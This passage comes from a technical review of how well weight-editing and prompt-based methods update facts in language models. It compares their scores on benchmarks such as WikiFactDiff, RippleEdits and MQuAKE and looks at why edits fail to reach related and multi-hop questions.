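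Plain fine-tuning had the highest generalisation success, but only because it damaged the model. Its gap hardly changed between the edited sentence and the rewordings, as one would expect if the new object had become a likely ending for almost any sentence. It also had by far the worst bleedover. Ammar Khodja and colleagues had the model continue each test sentence and measured how varied its word sequences were. The unedited model scored 5.2 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.6, which means the fine-tuned model was mostly repeating itself. Constrained fine-tuning avoided this damage but barely carried the fact over to new wordings.

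The prompt baseline was competitive without changing any weights. It gave a larger generalisation gap than MEND and did as little harm to similar facts as MEMIT. It did worse on randomly chosen facts, where its bleedover was 1.1 points. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that an unrelated sentence confuses the model, such as the running time of a television series just before a question about a town's population. They don't consider this a serious weakness, because a working system would seldom supply such a sentence.

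ROME, MEMIT and MEND all caused some bleedover on facts about similar subjects, but none that was measurable on random facts. A test with only random facts would have missed the damage. The damage was greater for subjects that were more similar or more popular. Popularity may matter because GPT-J knew more about famous subjects, and a fact can't lose much probability if the model gave it almost none before the edit.

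Neither set of test facts specifically covers other facts about the edited subject. After an edit to the United Kingdom's head of government, the closest test facts are about the heads of government of similar countries, not the British capital or currency. This is an important omission for ROME because it changes what the model retrieves when it reads the subject's name.

Small edits could also do damage that such tests don't detect. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's internal vectors vary enormously along some directions and hardly at all along others. In one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the widest spread was about 130 million times the narrowest. A change too small to matter along the widest direction can therefore be huge compared with the usual variation along the narrowest. They show mathematically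 that this holds for any edit that touches the narrow directions, but they don't claim that those directions carry meaning. The harm an edit does therefore still has to be measured by experiment, and for single edits it has mostly been small.

### How much old knowledge was there to replace?

Before any edit, GPT-J already gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 44.6% of cases, compared with about 50% for random guessing. On average, the new object's probability was only 1.4 points lower. GPT-J may have given the old object a much higher probability for some of the 10,412 facts, but such cases can't have been common unless it gave the new object a much higher probability in a similar number.

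The contents of the test set explain part of this. More than half of its distinct objects are numbers, dates or pieces of text rather than named entities. Ammar Khodja and colleagues removed most of the population figures, but those that remained still made up about one in six replacements. GPT-J had probably never memorised Japan's old population figure of 125.96 million, so it gave the new figure of 125.44 million at least as high a probability.

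*ScEdit* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested unedited GPT-J on subsets of WikiFactDiff and CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones. The model preferred the new object for 41% of the real changes in WikiFactDiff but only 14% of the invented ones in CounterFact. Real successors are often more plausible than random substitutes, which could account for some of the difference, but GPT-J clearly had more to unlearn in CounterFact.

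Many of the replacements in WikiFactDiff were therefore closer to additions for the model. The high success rates show that ROME can install a new answer, but they are weak evidence that it can displace an old one. CounterFact provides better evidence that it can. Li and colleagues found that ROME raised GPT-J's preference for the new object from 14% to 99.95% on the edited sentence. A cleaner test on real changes would include only those where the model gives the old answer before the edit.

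The lower scores should also be compared with the unedited model's. Constrained fine-tuning had a generalisation success of 53.6%, only 9.2 percentage points above the 44.4% the model scored without any editing.

### The updates nobody tested

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested only replacements, which make up a tenth of WikiFactDiff, because existing methods handle only replacement. They left additions and retirements for later.

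The success score compares the new object with an old one, and a newly added date of death has no old one. ROME's formula could still write the date, since it needs only a sentence and an ending, but researchers would have to score the result differently. A retirement is harder to write because when a player leaves a team and joins no other, there is no new name to put at the end of the sentence. New entities such as ChatGPT are also difficult because the edit would have to introduce the subject as well as the fact.

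### Comparing the answer with plausible wrong ones

The same research group later studied how to measure whether an update has worked. Orange's *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors*, the project page for a method that appeared at the COLING conference in 2025, argues that current evaluations often overestimate an update's success. It also criticises their use of incomplete sentences, because a model may continue a sentence without answering it, there may be several correct answers, and each answer can take several forms. For example, "Rishi Sunak", "Sunak" and "the Conservative leader" could all follow "The British government is led by", but the score counts only one of them.

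The project combines WikiFactDiff with distractors, which are plausible wrong answers. The model passes if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each distractor, so the probability it gives to harmless continuations doesn't matter. Efficacy success is the same test with only one distractor, the old object. In the made-up example, the model passed after one opening because it gave Sunak 8% and Johnson 5%. It would still have passed if it had given Theresa May 12%, even though she would have been the wrong answer and ranked above Sunak. Including her as a distractor would have caught that error.

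### Letting the model write its own answer

Even with distractors, the model only has to rank answers that someone else has written. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the answers that edited models write themselves. Their dataset, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three general-knowledge collections. They edited each model to correct one wrong answer at a time, then asked it the same question again. The average success rate for Llama 2 7B was 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% in earlier tests.

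That average includes GRACE (1%) and WISE (22%), which store edits in extra components instead of changing the original weights. A version of fine-tuning reached 61%, ROME 59%, MEMIT 55% and MEND 33%, for an average of 52%. This second average is the fairer comparison with the WikiFactDiff experiment, and it is still far below the earlier figures.

The new questions were not the main cause. When Yang and colleagues applied the usual lenient scoring to QAEdit, the methods averaged 95.6% across three models. When they applied their stricter scoring to CounterFact, the average there fell from 96.5% to 55.7%. They then made the test stricter one step at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B:

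| Test conditions, each added to those above | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual lenient test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| A task instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model builds on its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges whether the answer is right | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

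The lenient test uses teacher forcing. Before the model predicts each word, the program gives it the correct answer up to that point, whatever the model would have written. A model that gets the first name wrong can therefore still get credit for the surname. The lenient score is the proportion of word pieces that match, so a half-correct answer gets half the credit, whereas the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, marks each answer right or wrong.

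Letting the model stop by itself caused the largest drop for ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning. The lenient test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever comes next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics but then kept repeating his name. Another gave the correct date for April Fools' Day, 1 April, but then added that it ended at noon on 2 April. An edit that concentrates on raising the probability of a particular name does not train the model to finish the sentence.

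These results don't carry over directly to WikiFactDiff. QAEdit corrects mistakes about facts that may never have changed, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married, so it doesn't test replacing an outdated answer with a current one. But WikiFactDiff's efficacy and generalisation scores also fail to check what the model writes after the name, because they compare probabilities.

Yang and colleagues did not test whether supplying the fact in the prompt would have worked better. When Ren and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2026, a simple retrieval system outperformed every weight-changing method they tried. Progress on QAEdit has been modest in at least one newer type of model, the diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Guo and colleagues edited two of these models with a method built for them, and 33% of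 previously wrong answers became at least partly right in one model and 45% in the other.

### Later editing results on WikiFactDiff

*ScEdit* tests real changes in a more natural setting than a single incomplete sentence. Li and colleagues took 1,762 replacements from WikiFactDiff and had GPT-4 write "how to" questions that depend on them, with step-by-step answers that mention the old object. They cut each answer off just before the old object and checked whether the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one. In an example with an invented fact, Ford replaces Porsche as the maker of the Panamera, and the question asks how to book a maintenance service for the car. The missing word is still the changed fact itself, so the test covers a harder form of rewording but doesn't check what follows from the fact.

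ROME's success on GPT-J fell from 99.6% on the edited sentence to 74.3% in the instructions, and MEMIT's fell from 99.1% to 64.7%. The unedited model scored 39.6%. The prompt baseline fell less, from 98.2% to 85.1%, but caused more bleedover than either method. Plain fine-tuning scored 97.9%, again with the worst bleedover.

Even these scores may overstate how well the edits worked. On invented facts, ROME made Llama 3 8B prefer the new object 90% of the time in the same kind of test. But when the model wrote the full instructions itself, GPT-4 rated how well they fitted the new fact at only 4.3 out of 7 on average. Li and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two measures.

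Researchers still use the simple comparison. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new fact a higher probability than the old one, and lists this among the standard metrics.

In the most recent results on WikiFactDiff, Liu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in succession to each of three models. Their method, SCAN, keeps its changes outside the original weights and applies them when a question activates internal features similar to those activated by the edited sentence. On Llama 3.1 8B, SCAN scored 100% on the edited facts and 87% on rewordings. MEMIT scored almost zero on both, because long sequences of edits can ruin a model even when each edit would have worked alone.

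The successes are hard to interpret because Llama 3.1's training text probably already included many of the "new" facts. Meta gives the model's training cutoff as December 2023, and the later WikiFactDiff snapshot dates from February 2023. Li and colleagues left Llama 3 out of their test on real changes because its training text was more recent than the changes.

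## Facts that follow from the new one

The tests so far cover only the changed fact and facts that should have stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that also covers the consequences of a change. They define the "ripple effect" of an edit as all the facts a model has to add, change or drop after it. Giving the musician Prince one more sibling would have a small ripple effect, while moving Rome from Italy to France would have a large one, since the Colosseum would move too and the people of Rome would speak another language.

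### The six criteria of RippleEdits

An edit changes a triple (e, r, o) to (e, r, o\*). In the running example, the subject e is the United Kingdom, the relation r is head of government, and the object changes from Boris Johnson (o) to Rishi Sunak (o\*). Two criteria don't fit this example, so their rows use an invented edit from the benchmark, which makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

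| Criterion | What must hold after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts about e, o and o\* still obey the logical rules of the relation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | If o\* has the relation r′ to z\*, then following r and then r′ from e leads to z\* | The UK head of government is married to Akshata Murty |
| Compositionality II | If another subject e′ has the relation r′ to e, then following r′ and then r from e′ leads to o\* | The head of government of the country Oxford is in is Rishi Sunak |
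| Subject aliasing | The new fact holds under other names for e | The head of government of Britain is Rishi Sunak |
| Preservation | If r allows several objects, the existing ones remain | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Relations of e that don't depend on the edited one keep their objects | The capital of the United Kingdom is still London |

Logical generalisation and both kinds of compositionality use dependent questions, whose answers follow from the new fact. Subject aliasing uses a direct question about the new fact, but with another name for the subject. Preservation and relation specificity test for bleedover into facts that should stay the same. Relation specificity covers facts such as the British capital, a kind mostly missing from WikiFactDiff's test facts.

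A model can pass Compositionality II by answering "Rishi Sunak" to every question about Britain, because the right answer is the new object. Such repetition fails on Compositionality I, where the right answer, Akshata Murty, does not appear in the edit.

To generate the questions, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand which relations depend on each of 54 Wikidata relations, and wrote rules for working out the new answers. For example, if someone's mother changes, the rule for siblings gives the new mother's other children. The questions for relation specificity use relations that are not listed as dependent on the changed one.

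### True additions and invented replacements

Only the 2,000 edits in the Recent subset are true. Cohen and colleagues sampled them from triples that Wikidata's editors had modified during a 250-day period after July 2022, and each adds a fact that an older model presumably lacks. The Random and Popular subsets each contain 1,000 false edits, which replace a triple's object with one from another triple that has the same relation. For example, an edit may replace a capital with a different city, and one names Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina as Bill Gates's wife. Subjects in Random range from obscure to well documented, while those in Popular had one of Wikipedia's 1,000 most viewed pages in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

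"Recent" refers to the age of the Wikidata record, so the subset may include both real changes and old facts that were added late, in unknown proportions. Most entries have no old answer to replace.

Like Zhong and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues kept a question only if the model could already produce the facts behind it. They kept an edit only if the edited model gave the new object when asked directly. For GPT-J, an average of 801 of the 2,000 Recent edits and 33% of the questions remained. In the Popular subset, 760 of the 1,000 edits and 76% of the questions remained.

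These checks rule out missing knowledge as the reason for a failure, but they also give each method its own set of test questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses 100 Popular edits, but its scores are based on 18 to 99 of them, depending on the model, method and criterion. Two percentages may therefore cover quite different questions.

### Which consequences failed

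Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. For comparison, they also put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. A model passed if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens it generated.

They put the average accuracy of the editing methods at 38% to 66%, although the averages in their tables run from 38.8% to 71.4%. The prompt averaged 70% to 90%. It did better than ROME in every direct comparison except one, the Recent edits on GPT-NeoX-20B, where ROME scored 71.4% and the prompt 69.9%. The results for LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, show where the differences lie:

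| Criterion | Recent: ROME | Recent: prompt | Random: ROME | Random: prompt | Popular: ROME | Popular: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 16.7% | 59.6% | 54.3% | 71.1% | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Compositionality I | 47.8% | 74.8% | 35.5% | 73.8% | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Compositionality II | 50.0% | 85.0% | 49.5% | 80.3% | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Subject aliasing | 93.6% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
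| Preservation | 97.6% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 59.3% | 77.9% | 38.9% | 69.6% | 20.6% | 78.0% |
| Average | 60.8% | 82.8% | 48.7% | 82.5% | 49.4% | 81.3% |

On the Recent subset, the weight-changing methods did worst on logical generalisation, answering only 15% to 29% of those questions correctly across all the models. They scored 24% to 54% on Compositionality I and 21% to 69% on Compositionality II. Scores for subject aliasing and preservation were nearly perfect, which raises the averages. For LLaMA edited with ROME, the three criteria with dependent questions average 38%, well below the overall 60.8%. The preservation scores are weak evidence because the benchmark has only about one such question for every two edits.

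The methods also had different weaknesses. On GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets, MEND scored 39% on logical generalisation, compared with 27% for ROME and 29% for MEMIT. On both kinds of compositionality, MEND scored 17% or less, while ROME and MEMIT scored 35% to 39%.

Logical generalisation was harder for popular subjects than for random ones. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on Random edits and 5.5% on Popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because famous subjects have more related facts, all of which would have to change. A change of prime minister, for example, affects many related facts.

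In a sample of 200 questions that LLaMA failed after ROME edits, the model repeated the old answer only 20.5% of the time. It wrote something like "unknown" in 45% of cases and gave other wrong answers in the rest. If the same pattern holds for the spouse question, an edited model is more likely to give a vague answer or a different wrong one than to name Carrie Johnson.

*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 311,000 edits from 25 fields of knowledge. It built the test questions from chains of Wikidata triples, so one question may use another name for the subject, reverse a relation and pass through several entities. Its "generality" score combines these with simple rewordings. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.8% before any edit and 51.4% after editing with ROME, partly because ROME installed the edited fact itself only 76% of the time. When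 the prompt instead contained the new fact and some worked examples, the model scored 89.5%.

### Why an edit may not spread

An editing method adjusts the weights behind one answer. A second answer should change with it only if the model relies on some of the same weights for both. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measure this overlap with a quantity they call GradSim:

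GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here qₓ and aₓ are the question and original answer for the fact to be edited, q_y and a_y are those for a related fact, and ∇P is the gradient of the answer's probability. The cosine is 1 when the two facts depend on the weights in the same proportions and 0 when their gradients are perpendicular. Since the formula uses the original answers, a researcher can compute the cosine before making the edit.

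In an example from Qin and colleagues, an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian, which should change his language from English to Arabic. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and measured how much more likely the right new answers to related questions became. The correlation between this increase and GradSim was as high as 0.85. They found no such correlation for questions whose answers should stay the same.

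The points in Qin and colleagues' graphs fall into two clusters, which they think correspond to edits that worked and edits that failed. A gap between clusters can raise a correlation by itself, so the correlation of 0.85 may overstate how well GradSim ranks cases within each cluster. They state that they have not shown cause and effect, and they offer no remedy.

A high GradSim doesn't mean that a related answer will be correct either. After the DiCaprio edit, both models completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The positive and negative sentences have very similar gradients, so the edit spreads to the negative one, which it makes false. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, and that answer had a higher GradSim with the edit than "Arabic" did. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, GradSim between facts in the two languages was near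 zero, and edits in one language seldom reached the other.

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested GradSim on facts from many domains and found a weaker relationship. Its rank correlation with the size of the disturbance from an edit was between 0.31 and 0.69, and never above 0.47 on Llama 3 8B. Their own measure, CLaRE, compares the model's internal vectors at the last word piece of each fact's subject, and its correlation was 0.70 to 0.92. Because they count any change in an answer, in either direction, CLaRE can show an engineer which facts an edit is likely to disturb but not whether a dependent answer will be correct.

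The way ROME and MEMIT store a fact suggests a more specific explanation. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes the key in these methods as representing the subject, and the value as representing the relation and object together. The fact that Rishi Sunak is the new head of government is therefore stored under the United Kingdom, but a question about which country Sunak governs produces a key for Sunak. If the two keys have little in common, the edit has little effect and the model answers as before. This fits the low scores for logical generalisation, where many questions start from the old or new object.

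This explanation also fits the poor results for relation specificity. Questions about Britain's capital or currency produce the key for the United Kingdom, so they receive part of a correction meant for its head of government.

The spouse question also mentions the United Kingdom, so wrong answers to it need another explanation. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers one, based mainly on models that learned the new fact by fine-tuning. The model has to turn the phrase "the UK head of government" into an internal vector that represents Sunak, then use that vector to find his spouse. Shi found that this second step begins in the middle layers. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the new name at the output but hardly changes the vector in those layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in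 only 38% afterwards.

Shi then replaced only the vector, using the one the original model forms when it reads the new entity's name. This raised the failing methods' accuracy on Qwen2.5 from 21–28% to about 55%. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the second step works once it receives the right input.

### Training the editor on dependent questions

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, train MEND's second network on dependent questions instead of rewordings. At each training step, a program computes the gradient for a sentence that states a new fact, the second network transforms it, and the program applies the result to the language model. It then tests the changed model on P dependent questions and adjusts the second network to reduce

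loss = −(1/P) Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ),

where p(aᵢ | qᵢ) is the probability that the changed model gives the right answer to question i. Another term penalises changes to unrelated answers. Once training is complete, an edit needs only the new sentence. The questions are essential: in one version, replacing them with rewordings cut accuracy on dependent questions from 56.7% to 10.6%.

Liu and colleagues noticed that, of the 2,959 RippleEdits test questions whose answers should reflect the edit, a model could answer 1,373 by repeating part of the edit. Ordinary training on the new sentence raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on those questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the harder remaining ones. On the harder questions, MEMIT reached 12.7%, while PropMEND and putting the edit in the prompt both reached 22.4%.

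These scores are low partly because Liu and colleagues kept questions about obscure entities that the small model knew nothing about. They then wrote a cleaner test, Controlled RippleEdit, in which each edit introduces a fictional person or company connected to three well-known entities. In one edit, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the model has to name the currency of the country where he was born. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, where "seen" means that an entity or relation appeared during the second network's training.

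| What the dependent questions involve | No edit | Best other weight-changing method | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen entities and seen relations | 8.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| Unseen entities, seen relations | 6.8% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| Seen entities, unseen relations | 10.5% | 13.9% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| Unseen entities and unseen relations | 9.1% | 11.2% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

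The larger version has about 20 times as many weights in its second network and used 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000. These changes made it almost perfect on familiar material and moderately better when only the entities or only the relations were new, but no better when both were new.

An engineer could prepare for future news by covering common relations such as spouse and party, but could not cover every person who may come to matter. The row for unseen entities and seen relations is therefore the best guide to real updates, and in that row even the larger PropMEND trails the prompt by 17 points. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. It applies the same general approach to millions of Wikidata facts and finds that, as the edited model gets larger, accuracy on unfamiliar material rises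 faster with this approach than with fine-tuning.

PropMEND also has practical limits. Its second network is as large as the model it edits. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and they found early signs that the method makes long answers worse.

### Writing the consequences into the model too

Another approach is to work out which other facts follow from the new one before editing, then edit those too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches Wikidata for paths that often lead to the same object as a single relation. For instance, the path from a person to their father and then to his spouse often ends at the person's mother. The search produced 3,120 candidate rules. A language model judged how generally each one holds, and the final set contained about 180.

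Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. ChainEdit finds the rule that a father's spouse is the mother, queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and then writes into the model both that Alice's father is Carol and that her mother is Mary. On Popular edits to Llama 3 8B, this raised MEMIT's score for logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%. The combined score for the two kinds of compositionality rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%.

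Adding the extra facts lowered MEMIT's success on the edited fact from 99.8% to 90.0%. Both new facts have Alice as their subject, and MEMIT handles several edits to one subject badly. A corrected version, MEMIT-Merge, raised the figure to 98.2%, with similar gains in logical generalisation.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether missing knowledge explained the original failures. After they removed questions that relied on facts the model didn't have, MEMIT-Merge still got only 19.5% right on logical generalisation without the rules, compared with 71.0% with them. Even when the question supplied the missing intermediate fact, the score without the rules was only 33.1%.

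ChainEdit improves answers to related questions by adding the consequences of a new fact as further edits, rather than by getting the model to infer them. Once it has added the fact that Alice's mother is Mary, a question about Alice's mother tests an edited fact directly. The gain depends on having a suitable rule, because ChainEdit makes no extra edit for a consequence that no rule covers. Dong and colleagues mined their rules for the relations in RippleEdits, and they warn that a larger set of rules could make the number of edits grow exponentially.

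Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, supply derived facts to every method they compare. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT then scores 58.3% on logical generalisation, almost the same as with ChainEdit. Their method, JNO, plans all the edits together. It discourages very different outputs for facts with similar keys, and makes smaller changes where a key is close to the key of a fact that must stay the same. JNO scores 72.1% on logical generalisation, against 63.1% for the next best method, and its combined compositional score is 58.2% against 49.3%. But its success rate on the edited fact is 96.2%, about three points below the best rival, partly because JNO skips edits that it predicts will go wrong.

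### Writing the fact where the model reads it

The strongest results of 2026 come from LEGIBLE, which Shi developed from the experiment with replaced vectors. The method fine-tunes the model on the new fact and adds two terms to the loss:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the text, and w sets the weight of the additions. For the running example, L_read would compare two vectors at the layer where the second step finishes reading its input. One is the vector *h* that the edited model forms at the end of a phrase such as "the head of government of the United Kingdom". The other is the vector *e* that the original model forms at the end of "This is about Rishi Sunak". The term is

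L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

so it falls to zero when the model represents the phrase exactly as it represents Sunak. L_keep holds the corresponding phrases for three other subjects, such as France, close to where they were.

Shi tested LEGIBLE on 213 questions based on MQuAKE's invented changes. Like the spouse question, each asks for a fact about the new object. The model has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

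| Model | Same chains with original facts, before editing | Fine-tuning | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

The edited models combined a new fact with an old one more often than the unedited models combined two old ones. CaKE, which fine-tunes a model on practice questions written by another language model, scored between 27% and 34%, no better than plain fine-tuning.

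LEGIBLE's training includes no questions whose answers follow from a new fact, so the method is never trained on the relation in the second step, such as spouse. PropMEND's best scores, by contrast, depend on that training. The percentages aren't comparable because the models and questions differ, but LEGIBLE's gains are better evidence that a model can answer questions that follow from a new fact without training on that kind of question.

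Bleedover is still severe. Among facts with the same relation that the model answered correctly before the edit, LEGIBLE preserved 66% on Qwen2.5, 62% on Qwen3 and 46% on Llama 3. Plain fine-tuning preserved between 26% and 42%. Updating the British prime minister with LEGIBLE could therefore cause the model to get many other heads of government wrong. In the MQuAKE tests, Shi trained a separate set of added weights for each case, so the results don't show what happens when thousands of updates share one model. L_read works on phrases about the United Kingdom, so it's not obvious how it would help with a question that starts from Sunak.

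### When one event changes many facts

A limitation of all these methods is that they start from a single changed triple, while most real changes are events that alter several facts at once. In WikiFactDiff, Ronaldo's move to Saudi Arabia is an update to his teams, and any change to his place of residence would be a separate update, not linked to the first.

*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) treats the event itself as the edit. Its dataset, ELKEN, has a template for each type of event and a list of the triples that the event affects. When a player transfers, the club, league, coach, city and country of residence all change together. The player's shirt number becomes "unknown", a change that ordinary replacement edits can't express, because news of a transfer doesn't establish the new one.

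ELKEN also uses different kinds of event for training and testing. The training events include elections, deaths and divorces, while transfers, resignations and marriages appear only in the test. A method therefore can't succeed just by memorising what usually follows from a transfer. Ren and colleagues compared editing methods on three datasets, including ELKEN, but dropped its questions about future trends on the grounds that a forecast depends on more than the event in the edit.

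Describing the event behind an edit can also show which other facts should change. Suppose an edit states only that Alice and Carol are now siblings. Either Carol's father has adopted Alice or Alice's father has adopted Carol, and different facts change in each case. Dong and colleagues note that *EvEdit*, a 2024 paper on event-based editing, had already pointed out that a triple alone can't resolve this ambiguity. ChainEdit's rules list both possibilities and leave the choice to the user, whereas a sentence describing the adoption would show which one is correct.

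Templates like ELKEN's work well for events with a short, predictable list of effects. They are less suited to a change like Vietnam's 2025 merger of provinces, which put towns across the country in a new province. A template could state the rule in one sentence, but the model would still need to have learned each town's old province and to apply the rule to each town.

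## Questions that chain several facts, and updates by the hundred thousand

The question about a Vietnamese town's new province and the spouse question are both multi-hop questions. To answer one, a model must chain two or more facts through a linking entity that the question doesn't name, such as Rishi Sunak. MQuAKE-T, the source of the running example, contains only multi-hop questions about real changes. They make up only a small share of WikiBigEdit, but it is about 270 times larger and shows what happens when updates keep arriving.

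### Chains with one changed link

Zhong and colleagues built each MQuAKE-T question from a chain of two to four Wikidata triples. Exactly one triple in each chain changed between their two snapshots, and GPT-J could already recall the others. A language model wrote three versions of each question, and the model under test passes if it answers any of them correctly. Of the 1,868 questions, 1,421 chain two facts, 445 chain three, and 2 chain four.

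The table shows how GPT-J did after each kind of edit. The unedited model's scores count the old answers as correct.

| Method | Changed fact, asked directly | Chained question, immediate answer | Chained question, steps written out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 100% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

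Fine-tuning seldom taught the model the new fact, so it could hardly succeed on questions that chain several facts. The other three methods taught the model nearly every fact, but only MEND let it use a useful share of them in chained questions. MEND's lead may not hold on other tests, since it did much worse than ROME on the compositional questions in RippleEdits. Every method did better when the model wrote out its steps, because it could then name Sunak before naming his spouse. Even then, ROME got only one question in nine right.

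*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) attributes the failures to edits made in layers that are too shallow. To answer who leads the government of the country that contains Oxford, the model first works out that the country is the United Kingdom, then retrieves the head of government from deeper layers than ROME and MEMIT usually change. Those layers still hold the old fact. The paper proposes a second round of edits that starts from multi-hop sentences. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses a simpler method, repeating the ROME edit in several layers of GPT-J, and gains 15.5 percentage points on two-hop questions from MQuAKE.

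This explanation fits chains in which the changed fact comes second. In the spouse question the changed fact comes first, so a better fit is Shi's finding that the model's internal vector never comes to represent Sunak.

### Answering one step at a time

Zhong and colleagues responded to these failures with MeLLo, a method that leaves the weights alone and keeps each new fact as a sentence in an external memory. The model then works through the question in steps:

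1. It writes a first sub-question, such as "Who is the UK head of government?", and a tentative answer, "Boris Johnson".
2. A search program finds the stored sentence closest in meaning to the sub-question.
3. The model judges whether that sentence contradicts its tentative answer. If so, it switches to the stored answer, "Rishi Sunak".
4. It writes the next sub-question, "Who is Rishi Sunak's spouse?", and repeats the process until it reaches the end of the chain.

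When memory held the edit for only one question at a time, GPT-J answered 85.9% of MQuAKE-T correctly. With the edits for all 1,868 questions, it answered 30.7%, because the search could retrieve many wrong sentences. The accuracy of GPT-3, a far larger model, fell only from 91.1% to 85.5%. The method therefore depends heavily on how well the model splits up questions and rejects irrelevant facts.

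A model can also reach the right final answer through a wrong intermediate one. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced a stricter score, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer matches the intended chain. The score works only for methods that write out their steps in order, so it can't show whether a model that gives only a final answer reached it through the right intermediate ones.

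### Errors in MQuAKE

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the MQuAKE dataset in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and reported that up to 33% or 76% of it was corrupt, depending on how a researcher runs the test. MQuAKE's first authors, who include a different Zhong, confirmed the findings.

The 33% is for a set of 3,000 questions about invented changes when all the edits are applied together. One edit makes Black Speech, a language invented by Tolkien, the official language of Helsinki, while another question assumes that Helsinki still uses Finnish. A model that has absorbed all the edits can't give both expected answers. Real changes rarely conflict like this, since they all happened in the same world, and the audit found only one such case in MQuAKE-T.

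The 76% applies to MQuAKE-T only if a researcher makes the edits behind 100 questions, then also asks the other 1,768 and expects the old answers. Many questions depend on the same change, so 1,421 of those old answers are no longer right. The original test never asked the unedited questions. Still, the overlap means that MQuAKE-T covers far fewer changes than questions, so its percentages are less certain than they look.

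Incomplete questions are a bigger problem for MQuAKE-T as Zhong and colleagues used it. In 233 cases, or 12%, all three versions of the question omit part of the chain. In one example from the invented set, the question should ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions ask only about Mohler's own religion. Zhong, Lu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite every question and removed four duplicates from MQuAKE-T. With Vicuna-7B and every edit in memory, MeLLo's score rose from 30.8% to 44.4%. Most of that gain presumably came from the clearer questions, since there was little else to correct. But MeLLo had originally scored 51.3% with Vicuna-7B on the uncorrected questions, so the difference between the two runs on those questions was larger than the gain from correcting them.

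These errors don't explain the poor results of ROME and MEMIT, because a 12% share of faulty questions can't account for a score as low as 0.3%. The original team's 2024 correction left MQuAKE-T unchanged. On invented changes, it lowered ROME's score from 7.6% to 7.4% and the unedited model's from 43.4% to 40.5%. The errors affect the scores of good methods much more. With Llama 3.1 8B and all 3,000 invented edits in memory, correcting the dataset raised the score of one method, GWalk, from 39.6% to 71.5%.

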